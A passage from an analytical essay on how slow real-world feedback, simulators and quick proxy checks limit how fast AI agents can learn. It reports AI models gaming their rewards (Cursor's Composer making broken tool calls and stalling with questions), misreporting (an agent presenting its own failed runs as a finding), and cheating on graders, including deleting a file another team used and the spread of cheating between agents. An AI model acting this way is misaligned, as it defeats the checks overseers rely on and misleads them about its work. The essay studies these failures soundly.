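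Even in a stable world, the favourable 2013 result holds only if the delay is independent of the outcome. Lancewicki and colleagues point out that this is often not the case, for instance in clinical trials, where some side effects take longer than others to appear. If bad contracts lead to lawsuits years later while good ones are confirmed on the delivery date, the record on day 90 shows too few failures, and the option with the slowest failures looks best. When delay and outcome are independent, a learner does nearly as well even if it hears about only half of its decisions. When they are linked, it may have to wait for a fraction of about 1 − Δ/4 of the results. For the two clauses above, that is all but about 2 in every 10,000 results, so a few very slow cases could determine the length of the wait.

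### How few rounds can be enough

The company also wants to know how many times it must stop, look at results and change course. Clinical researchers have the same problem because they treat patients in groups. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, studied a choice between two treatments for *T* patients in *M* batches, where the results of one batch arrive before the next begins. Their procedure gives both treatments to equal numbers of patients until a statistical test shows that one is better, and then uses only that one. If the test is still undecided when the last batch starts, everybody in it gets the treatment with the better average so far. With well-chosen batch sizes, the worst-case regret grows roughly as

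*T* ^ (1 / (2 − 2^(1 − *M*))).

The table applies the formula to 30,000 cases. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so only the proportions between the numbers matter.

| Batches | Waits before the final choice | Regret grows as | Value for 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | *T*^(2/3) | 965 |
| 3 | 2 | *T*^(4/7) | 362 |
| 4 | 3 | *T*^(8/15) | 244 |
| 5 | 4 | *T*^(16/31) | 205 |
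| No limit | After every case | *T*^(1/2) | 173 |

A second wait removes more than half of the regret, and waits after the fourth add little. Coming close to the optimum over *T* cases takes about log₂(ln *T*) batches, which is between three and four for 30,000 cases and still below five for a billion. The batches must start small and grow quickly, since equal batches waste too many cases in the first one. Perchet and colleagues mention a study that checked patients' infection status six months after treatment. It would take a year and a half with their batch design, but 28 years with a standard algorithm that changes course up to 56 times.

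This is good news for learning quickly from slow results, but the theorem covers only a choice between options that somebody has already listed. An engineer correcting the contract agent doesn't have such a list. The second version may fail in ways that nobody thought of while the first was in use.

Tasks with many steps also need more rounds. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many times a developer must deploy a new version of a learner when each deployment can collect a large number of cases. For a task of *H* steps, with *d* numbers describing each situation and action, and *N* cases per deployment, the worst case requires on the order of

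*H* / log_*d*(*NH*)

deployments. The reason is that a learner which handles the early steps badly never reaches the later ones, and so collects no experience of them. Huang and colleagues give the example of a patient who abandons an ineffective treatment before its next stage. A purchasing agent similarly can't learn how suppliers behave when a contract comes up for renewal if its first contracts go so badly that nobody renews.

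In such tasks, running more copies does little to reduce the number of deployments needed, because *N* appears only inside a logarithm. With 20 steps and *d* equal to 10, increasing the cases per deployment from 100,000 to 10 billion reduces the number of deployments only from about three to about two. Having the copies behave differently helps more. The developer needs about *d* × *H* deployments if every copy must follow the same fixed policy, but only about *H* if the copies follow a varied mixture of policies. These are worst-case figures, and a developer may need fewer deployments if the agent can start in the middle of a task, for example with contracts that humans negotiated and that are now due for renewal.

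For tasks of this kind, the summary of *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives the best possible number of batches as on the order of *H* + log log *T*, where *H* is the task length and *T* is the number of cases. The task length therefore adds far more batches than the number of cases does.

The speed-up from running many copies can depend on how often they share what they learn. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) studies *k* learners searching for the best option. When they shared results only once, at the end, the group learned √*k* times faster than a single learner, so 100 learners were ten times faster than one. A simple majority vote gave no speed-up. To learn *k* times faster, they had to share results in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm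 of the precision they wanted. Copies of an AI can share results far more easily than this model assumes, but they still have to wait for the results to arrive.

### Training steps and learning rounds

The same diminishing returns appear inside the training of a neural network. At each step, the training program averages over a batch of examples to estimate which change to the network would reduce its errors. A small batch gives a noisy estimate. A large one gives a precise estimate, and once the estimate is precise, further examples hardly improve it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that the number of steps *S* and the number of examples *E* needed to reach a given performance follow

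(*S*/*S*min − 1) × (*E*/*E*min − 1) = 1,

where *S*min and *E*min are the smallest numbers that could suffice. They call *E*min/*S*min the critical batch size. A developer who trains with batches of that size needs twice the minimum of both. With batches ten times larger, training takes only 10% more steps than the minimum but 11 times the minimum number of examples. No amount of data reduces the steps below *S*min.

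The formula comes from a simplified local approximation of training that assumes, among other things, that the developer always picks the best step size. It still fitted most of the training runs the researchers measured, from image recognition to Atari games. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 examples for a small image model to more than 10 million observations for the video game Dota 2. It usually grew at least tenfold during training, and the researchers expect it to be larger for harder tasks and for tasks with rare rewards. Parallel experience may therefore help an advanced agent on a difficult task more than it helps a beginner.

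Developers take many training steps in each learning round by reusing stored results. If every step had to wait 90 days for fresh results, 1,000 steps would take almost 250 years. But stored results describe the behaviour of an older version of the model, so they become less informative as the model changes. One company has dealt with this by making the whole loop extremely fast.

### Cursor's two-hour and five-hour loops

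Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses the tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and that the company retrains it on how users respond to its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and making no suggestion scores 0. Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected score only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

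The company's training method needs data from the version it is currently improving, so the company must release a new version and watch how users respond at each step. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the model receives roughly 25 to 33 million requests. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, which is useful but different from writing better code.

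In March 2026 the company described a similar loop for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours, which includes collecting billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interactions, updating the model, checking it on test suites and releasing it. At that rate, Composer could go through more than 400 cycles in the 90 days the contract agent needs for one. In a comparison on live users, edits by the retrained model stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest for so many opportunities to learn, but small improvements can add up over repeated cycles.

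Composer also learned to exploit its reward. The developers at first discarded examples with invalid calls to software tools, so the model began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The team corrected both problems, the second after monitoring showed that the model was editing less and less. A fast loop therefore helps engineers catch a faulty reward, provided the fault affects something they measure every day.

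Slow damage to a codebase is harder to catch. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion within seconds, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but a security hole or a design that is hard to maintain may go unnoticed for months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. Adopting Cursor made the code about 9% more complex than the projects' other changes would explain. A doubling of complexity was associated with a 64.5% drop in the amount of code that developers later added, and a threefold increase would cancel the initial gain in speed. The study covers the product as a whole and does not show that retraining on user responses made the code worse. But it does identify a slowdown that comes too late to be reflected in a user's decision to accept or reject a suggestion.

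Longer tasks will slow the loop down. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours, with users responding less often but judging a finished piece of work. A single verdict on a long task also gives little information about individual steps. In a May 2026 update on Composer 2.5, Cursor noted that one mistaken tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. The company now inserts a written hint at the point of the mistake and trains the model towards the behaviour the hint produces. The model learns more from each result this way, but a person or an automated check must first identify the mistake. Nobody could have written such a hint for the contract agent's bad clause before the delivery date.

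### Three hundred years of experience in four months

In an essay on data bottlenecks for Forethought, Davidson imagines gathering experience of ordinary jobs very quickly by having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras. Within four months, an AI would have 300 years of experience of that job. The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 people times four months is 4,000 months, or 333 years.

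But the years were recorded in parallel, and no recording is longer than four months, so none can show both a decision and its result if the result takes longer than that to appear. Even if delivery is due 90 days after signing, only contracts signed in the first month reach their delivery date before the recording ends, so three-quarters of the decisions have no known outcome. If each of the 1,000 people signs one contract per working day, they sign about 80,000 in all. If 1 contract in 1,000 is a serious mistake, about 80 are bad, and about 20 of those have come to light by the last day.

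The organisers can handle moderate delays simply by switching the cameras off after four months and collecting delivery records for another three. By month seven, every contract has its outcome, and the AI has 333 years of decisions with known results. The delay adds to the total only once, as in the stable setting that Joulani and colleagues analysed. This works less well for a drug or a building, because the organisers would have to wait years. They would do better to look for old decisions with known outcomes, though archives rarely contain the equivalent of head-camera footage.

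Davidson's calculation is a good answer to the objection that there are too few examples of each job. It assumes that the AI can learn about as much from an example as a human can. Davidson allows that skills specific to a single role would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who does it, and regards companies' refusal to share their data as a bigger uncertainty than the recording time. The recordings also contain human mistakes, and an agent trained on them may fail in ways that no purchasing employee ever did, so the company would still need the 90-day test.

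### Mistakes that all copies share

Running a thousand copies of one agent helps expose rare faults, because together they meet more situations than a single copy would. But they don't provide a thousand independent judgements, because they tend to misread the same clause in the same way. A thousand human buyers differ in training and temperament, so some of them will notice a trap that others miss.

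Suppose one unusual clause appears in 1 contract in 1,000, and the agent always gets it wrong. At 1,000 contracts a day, the company signs 90 bad contracts in the 90 days before the first one is discovered. At 100,000 a day, it signs 9,000. The company can limit the damage to about 30 bad contracts by stopping after 30,000 contracts and waiting, without losing any evidence the test requires. For most of the 90 days, 695 copies then stand idle or do work whose results the company can check sooner.

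Gathering the test contracts quickly also limits the conditions they cover. At 100,000 contracts a day, the agent signs all 30,000 in just over seven hours, so they all reflect one day's prices, shortages and supplier habits. A clean result is therefore weak evidence about how the agent would cope with a winter fuel shortage or a trick that suppliers discover in the spring. Clustered failures of the kind that Salako and Zhao describe are less of a problem if the clusters are short, because the company can collect ten times as many contracts in three days. But those contracts still wouldn't cover later seasons. To get evidence about a full year of conditions, the company must spread the signing over a year, and the last result then arrives after about 455 days, however many copies it runs.

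## When a simulation can stand in for the world

Running more copies of the contract agent can't shorten the 90-day wait, but an accurate simulator could remove much of it. If a computer model of suppliers, prices and deliveries predicted within minutes how a contract would turn out, the company could run many learning rounds in a day. The model's usefulness depends on how closely its results match real ones, and researchers have recently measured this match in simulators for robots and for customer service.

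### AlphaZero and the rules of chess

Simulation has worked best in board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. It began with random moves and played against itself. Each game counted as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training adjusted a neural network to predict these results and choose better moves. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours, and the champion shogi program after less than two. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games, and the full training run for each of the three games covered nearly three billion board positions from millions of matches.

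AlphaZero's chess simulator was perfect because the rules define the game completely. A position allows the same moves in the computer as on a wooden board, and checkmate wins on both. The result is known as soon as the game ends, and it is the outcome the developers care about rather than a proxy for it. AlphaZero could also learn by playing against itself, because a move that works against very strong play usually works against weaker play too.

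Few practical tasks have all these features. Proving a theorem in a formal language does, as does writing a program to satisfy a complete mathematical specification. Some AI research comes close, since a researcher who wants a lower error on a fixed set of test data can run the experiment. A supply contract has these features only in part. Software can check that the prices add up and the dates are consistent, but no set of rules determines whether the supplier will deliver.

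### Robots and simulated physics

A physics engine calculates how objects move and collide from their shapes, masses and friction. Since the developers never know these properties exactly, they vary them at random during training so that the robot doesn't depend on one set of values.

For *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a real table with a cheap robot arm, and collected 3,629 demonstrations by having people steer the simulated arm. Lighting, camera positions, backgrounds and robot colours varied at random in most of the demonstrations. Hickok then tested five control systems on the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and in reality. None of the five had trained on real data from that table.

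| Control system | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, using Galaxea 0.5 to grasp objects | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The simulation ranked the five systems correctly but overestimated how well each one performed. The real arm failed in 146 of its 225 attempts. The matching simulated attempt also failed in 89 of those cases, or about six in ten, and succeeded in the other 57. Much of the gap on one group of tasks came from a single error in the weight of a plastic bin. The real bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place.

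Other simulators have ranked systems less accurately. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares 11,800 simulated attempts with 1,115 real ones, using five robot-control models and three existing simulators. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation, was 0.40 for the worst simulator and 0.70 for the best. The best simulator was also the one where the changes that gave models the most trouble, above all unfamiliar objects, were the same as in reality. Training the models a little more in that simulator raised the correlation to 0.88, but the researchers warn that too much training makes a model fit fixed movements and hides how well it copes with anything new.

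A simulator can be good enough for practice even if it is too inaccurate for a final test. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot that learned from 100 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded in 43.3% of real attempts, compared with 46.7% for one that learned from 100 real demonstrations. With 800 simulated demonstrations, success rose to 66.7%. Each simulated demonstration helped slightly less than a real one, but the developers could produce many more. The best robot still failed in a third of its attempts, while the contract agent already fails in only 1 of 1,000.

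### Learned world models

Someone has to describe every object to a physics engine. A learned world model avoids this work. It is a neural network, trained on recordings, that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each movement.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted the video generator Veo 2 for this purpose. The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot-control model on five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low, whereas Hickok's were too high. A developer therefore can't apply one standard correction to simulated results. The simulated attempts lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

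The same team used the model to look for dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. In one simulated scene, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand, and the team then saw the unsafe behaviour on a real robot with props. Learned models can also be fast. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a ranking of eight control models that closely matched a real-world leaderboard. The ranking took 100 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, and a developer could shorten that by spreading the work over many chips.

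Learned models are weakest at predicting failure, which is what a reliability test needs most. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails, but the predicted video shows a clean lift. The researchers attribute this to training data in which most attempts succeed. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) measured the problem by giving world models sequences of movements already confirmed to fail. After further training on the standard data, one model still rated 80% of 484 such sequences as likely to succeed.

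To fix this, the researchers took successful recordings, altered the movements (for example by releasing the grip too early), carried out the altered versions to see what happened, and trained the model on the results. Across four training runs, the share of failures that the model mistook for successes fell to between 30% and 43%. In tests on a real arm, it fell from 90% to 33%. On one group of tasks, however, the model still distinguished failures from successes no better than chance. In the main comparison, the share of successful attempts that it wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%.

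An archive of supply contracts has the same imbalance in an extreme form, with 999 sound contracts for every seriously bad one. Like Xu and colleagues, the company could deliberately alter sound contracts, but to confirm the outcomes it would have to sign contracts it expected to go wrong and wait 90 days.

### Language models as customers

Negotiation depends on people more than on physics, so the most relevant simulators for the contract agent are language models that play the other party. Developers already use them to test customer-service agents. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The people and the simulators played customers with the same instructions, and both dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

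The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people. When a general-purpose language model simulated the people, the success rate was higher for most models, up to 77.8%. At that highest rate, the agent failed in 22.2% of tasks instead of 36.4%, so the simulation could have reproduced at most about six in ten of the failures with real people, and fewer if some of the simulated failures occurred on other tasks.

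The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They gave all the relevant details at once, stayed polite and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes. Very short messages made up 29% of real people's messages but 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and when the researchers told one model to behave more like the people they had observed, its overall realism score fell.

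The errors can also go in both directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. The mismatch was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. A simulator that a company has checked against its domestic suppliers may therefore be wrong about foreign ones.

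### How learners exploit a simulator's errors

A simulator can be accurate for ordinary behaviour and still fail when a learner trains in it, because training favours any action that scores well, even if it does so only because of an error in the simulator. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot to lift a box, with all training done inside a world model built from 16.5 hours of recordings. The robot learned a hand movement that made the simulated box jump into its grasp. In another case, the hand pulled the box closer without touching it.

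The researchers ran these tricks on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the world model on the recordings. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data in total. The robot then lifted the real box in 8 out of 10 attempts, compared with 7 out of 10 for a robot that had learned by imitating people. The repair needed little data, but it took several rounds in a row, and if each round had to wait 90 days for its results, seven rounds would take 630 days.

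Some errors in a contract simulator would show up much sooner. If simulated suppliers accept a clause that real ones refuse, the company will find out in its next negotiation. It needs the full 90 days only to find errors about what happens after signing, such as whether a supplier meets a tight deadline it accepted.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the problem. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let *J*(π) be the average reward that policy π earns in the real world, and *Ĵ*(π) the average reward it earns in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

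*J*(π) > *J*(π′) but *Ĵ*(π′) > *Ĵ*(π).

A simulator can rank a policy above one that works better in the real world. For a learner choosing from a continuous range of policies, the paper proves that, under mild conditions, any useful simulator either ranks every pair of policies correctly or reverses at least one pair. Under these conditions, a useful simulator therefore can't be merely coarse, sometimes treating a better and a worse policy as equal but never reversing their order.

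The theorem doesn't determine how much worse the chosen policy is, or whether training will ever find it. The researchers also derive how far ahead the learner can plan while keeping the loss below a chosen limit, since errors have less time to build up in shorter plans. Planning a short way ahead helps less with contracts, because the results that matter come at the end.

Failures that a simulator leaves out are harder to deal with than errors that are visible in it. Suppose the developers of a contract simulator never thought of port strikes. An agent trained in it has no reason to ask for a strike clause, and running ten million simulated contracts instead of ten thousand won't reveal the gap. A tester watching the simulation won't notice it either, because the simulated deliveries all look normal.

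### How to judge a simulator

The evidence suggests a simple procedure for deciding how far to trust a simulator:

1. Record what the simulator predicts for a set of real cases before anyone knows the results.
2. When the results arrive, compare them with the predictions. Check the order of the versions, the overall failure rate and the particular failures separately, because a simulator can be right about one and wrong about another.
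3. Train the agent in the simulator, then repeat the comparison with the trained agent.

The last step matters because training changes the agent's behaviour, often leading it into situations where the simulator is wrong. A simulator that passed the first comparison may therefore fail the second without having changed.

The company can sometimes make the first comparison without waiting 90 days, by using old contracts that the simulator's builders did not use. Suppose it has 30 serious mistakes on record and the simulator reproduces 27 of them. The best estimate is that the simulator reproduces 90% of serious mistakes, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. The company should also replay sound contracts. If the simulator wrongly predicted trouble for 1% of them, there would be about ten false alarms for each real mistake. Old contracts cannot replace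 the second comparison, because the newly trained agent did not sign any of them.

### Information that only other people's choices create

One objection is that a simulator cannot supply preferences nobody has yet revealed. Reed acknowledges that this is basically the argument of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that economic knowledge is scattered among many people and comes together only through what they buy and sell.

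Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. Reed spends weeks planning a strategy for each game, but the plan has almost no predictive value after about five minutes, once the other players start making their own choices. AlphaZero didn't have this difficulty, because chess has two players with directly opposed interests. In a game with alliances and bargains, a program that practises against copies of itself learns which bargains the copies accept, but people may accept different ones. The overly agreeable customers in Zhou and colleagues' study are an example, although the researchers could measure the difference there because real people were available.

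The argument is strongest where the result that matters is what people choose, such as whether customers will want a new kind of product. It is weaker for the contract agent, whose work is mostly familiar. The company can also prepare for suppliers who try to exploit the agent, without predicting what they will do, by training a second AI to play a supplier who looks for harmful clauses the agent will accept. This might expose a weakness before a real supplier finds it, which can lower the failure rate. But it can't measure that rate, because it doesn't show how many real suppliers would have tried the same trick.

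### Whether a little real data is enough

A more general objection is that simulation is circular. Transformer reports that sceptics think today's models do not understand messy real settings well enough to produce realistic data about them, and will not until they have such data. If that were strictly true, a simulator could never reduce the need for real experience, because building it would require all the experience it was meant to replace.

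The humanoid robot is a counterexample. Amigo and colleagues built a world model from a total of 20.9 hours of recordings, and the robot then practised in it for about 4 million steps, or roughly 110 hours at ten steps a second. The recordings came mostly from unstructured play, so much of the data was unrelated to the task. Building the world model still took real data, but less than the same method would have needed to learn directly on the robot.

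Optimists reply that a simulator doesn't have to be right as long as someone corrects it with a small number of real results. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, turned this idea into a statistical method. A tester runs many simulated cases, picks a few of them at random, and carries those out in reality as well. The estimate of real performance is then

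average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired cases.

Hickok's best system, for example, scored about 83% on the full simulated benchmark, but on the paired cases it did 20 percentage points worse in reality than in simulation. The corrected estimate is therefore about 63%. The method gives a valid margin of error no matter how biased the simulator is, provided that the tester chose the pairs at random from the conditions that matter. If the simulator is poor, the margin is no narrower than the real trials alone would give.

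Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials to reach similar certainty in their experiments with robot arms. Simulation did not reduce the number of real trials when it differed too much from reality. If the company needed a quarter fewer contracts, its test would be about a week shorter at 1,000 contracts signed a day, and about two hours shorter at 100,000. The 90-day wait would remain in both cases.

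The method also works much better for common failures than for rare ones. A robot that fails in a third of its attempts will produce plenty of failures to compare within a few dozen trials. An agent that fails once in 10,000 contracts probably won't fail in the first thousand, so the company would learn almost nothing about the failures that the simulator leaves out. To show that those failures alone are rarer than 1 in 10,000, the company would still need the full 30,000 real contracts. A small real sample can therefore correct an average or confirm a ranking, as the optimists say, but it can't establish a very low failure rate.

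### What a simulator saves the contract agent

Without a simulator, the company needs about 270 days at 100,000 contracts a day to complete two learning rounds, each of which cuts the failure rate tenfold, and the final test. Suppose a simulator reproduces nine in ten of the agent's present failures, and engineers correct all of these within a few days without adding new faults. The failure rate then falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, as it would have after the first learning round. The second round and the final test remain, so the total falls to about 180 days.

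| Share of failures reproduced | Failure rate after work in the simulator | Slow learning rounds still needed | Total with final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 270 days |
| 60% | 1 in 2,500 | 2 | 270 days |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 180 days |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 90 days |

A share of six in ten, as in Hickok's experiment, is not enough to save a round. If the company ran only one slow round, the agent would reach about 1 in 25,000 and have a 30% chance of passing the final test. Even a simulator that reproduced 27 of 30 past mistakes could have a true rate anywhere from 73% to 98%, so it is somewhat uncertain whether the company would save 90 days.

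The saving also depends on having a record of those past mistakes. A company with a brand-new agent would have to sign contracts and wait 90 days to find out how many failures its simulator reproduces, which would use up the time it hoped to save. The remaining slow round also provides the comparison between the simulator and the newly trained agent.

No simulator in the table removes the need for the final test. Once the engineers have fixed every failure the simulator can reproduce, the only original failures left are those it cannot reproduce. Running more simulated contracts provides no evidence of how common those are.

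## When a quick check predicts the slow result

Even without a good simulator, the company can look for early evidence about its real contracts. It might run a set of tests on each draft, have a grader model score it, or check ten days after signing whether the supplier has booked production time. The company uses these quick checks in place of the slow result on the delivery date.

To guide learning, a quick check has to rank versions of the agent in the same order as the real results would, but it doesn't have to get the failure rate right. Engineers can still pick the best version using a grader that overrates every version by the same amount. As with a simulator, the order must also stay correct after engineers train the agent against the check. A grader may be accurate for the contracts the agent wrote last month but misleading for those it writes after learning what scores well.

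### Complete and partial checks

For some work, passing the check is the whole goal. If a mathematician writes a proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs, a small program verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. Unless that program has a bug, only a valid proof of the statement will pass. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made proof, checked in this way, that the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. Physicists use this theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that by 12 November, physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the Lean version, but the company had not released the 1,147-page written proof.

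People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually much less work than following a thousand-page proof. An AI that learns to prove theorems can therefore go through many learning rounds a day with little risk of being rewarded for a false proof. This may be partly why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

Most checks cover only part of a task, so a system can pass them and still fail. For example, a contract with correct arithmetic may still leave the company without a part it needs. Researchers have measured how much software tests miss.

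### Code that passed its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an AI model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it. The model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and an automatic grader runs two sets of tests. One set failed before the human fix and should now pass, and the other passed before and should still pass. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the problems are flawed.

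In a study of whether such patches are good enough to use, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. The patches covered 95 problems and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model as good as the original programmers would score 100%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

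Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not solve the reported problem, even though they had passed every test. On average, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the grader's. They also seemed to rise more slowly from year to year, but that result depends on which models the researchers include.

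The tests ranked the models roughly correctly, since newer models generally did better both on the tests and with the maintainers. But the tests could be misleading about the improvement from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests noticeably more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the share of its patches that maintainers would accept hardly rose. Most of the extra patches that passed had poor code quality. An automated engineer that relied on the tests would have counted this as a clear improvement.

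Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in the maintainers' sample. They reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one of those problems.

The rejection rate probably overstates how far the agents were from useful work, because they had a single attempt and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to comments. The models are also more than a year old. However, a maintainer's approval is a fairly quick check too, and the study could not measure how often an approved patch causes a fault that shows only months later.

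### Benchmark scores and office work

Epoch AI has also tested whether models that do well on benchmarks can do its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong et al. would have rejected or revised every output if a human had submitted it.

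In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A quick check based on whether the report was clear and the result striking might have scored this work highly.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met its standard for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so the index did not reflect a large difference in how well they did this work. These are only a few tasks from one organisation, and the gap might be smaller elsewhere.

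Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a problem for a company that uses one AI model to grade another, especially if the two are closely related and likely to share preferences. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on an AI reviewer alone to judge automated research.

### Agents that cheat on the check

An agent can also pass a check by cheating, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. The security company Gray Swan began publishing measurements of this behaviour in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the full range of results.

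| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using. Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times, so the figures are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even the lowest rate, 8 in 1,000, is higher than the contract agent's current failure rate, though the two are hard to compare because most contracts offer no obvious way to cheat.

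Cheating can greatly inflate a score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 22 models passed cybersecurity tasks 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. When inflation varies this much between models, the check can also rank them in the wrong order. Explicit warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

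Agents in teams can pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat. A check tested only on single agents therefore may not work for a large team of automated researchers who read each other's submissions.

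### When the score rises and the result gets worse

A check can also fail without any cheating, because a system has trained against it for too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well with it. Measuring real human preferences throughout the experiment would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of the humans. They then trained smaller proxy models on its judgements.

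They then optimised a language model against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model generates *n* answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers get higher proxy scores. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

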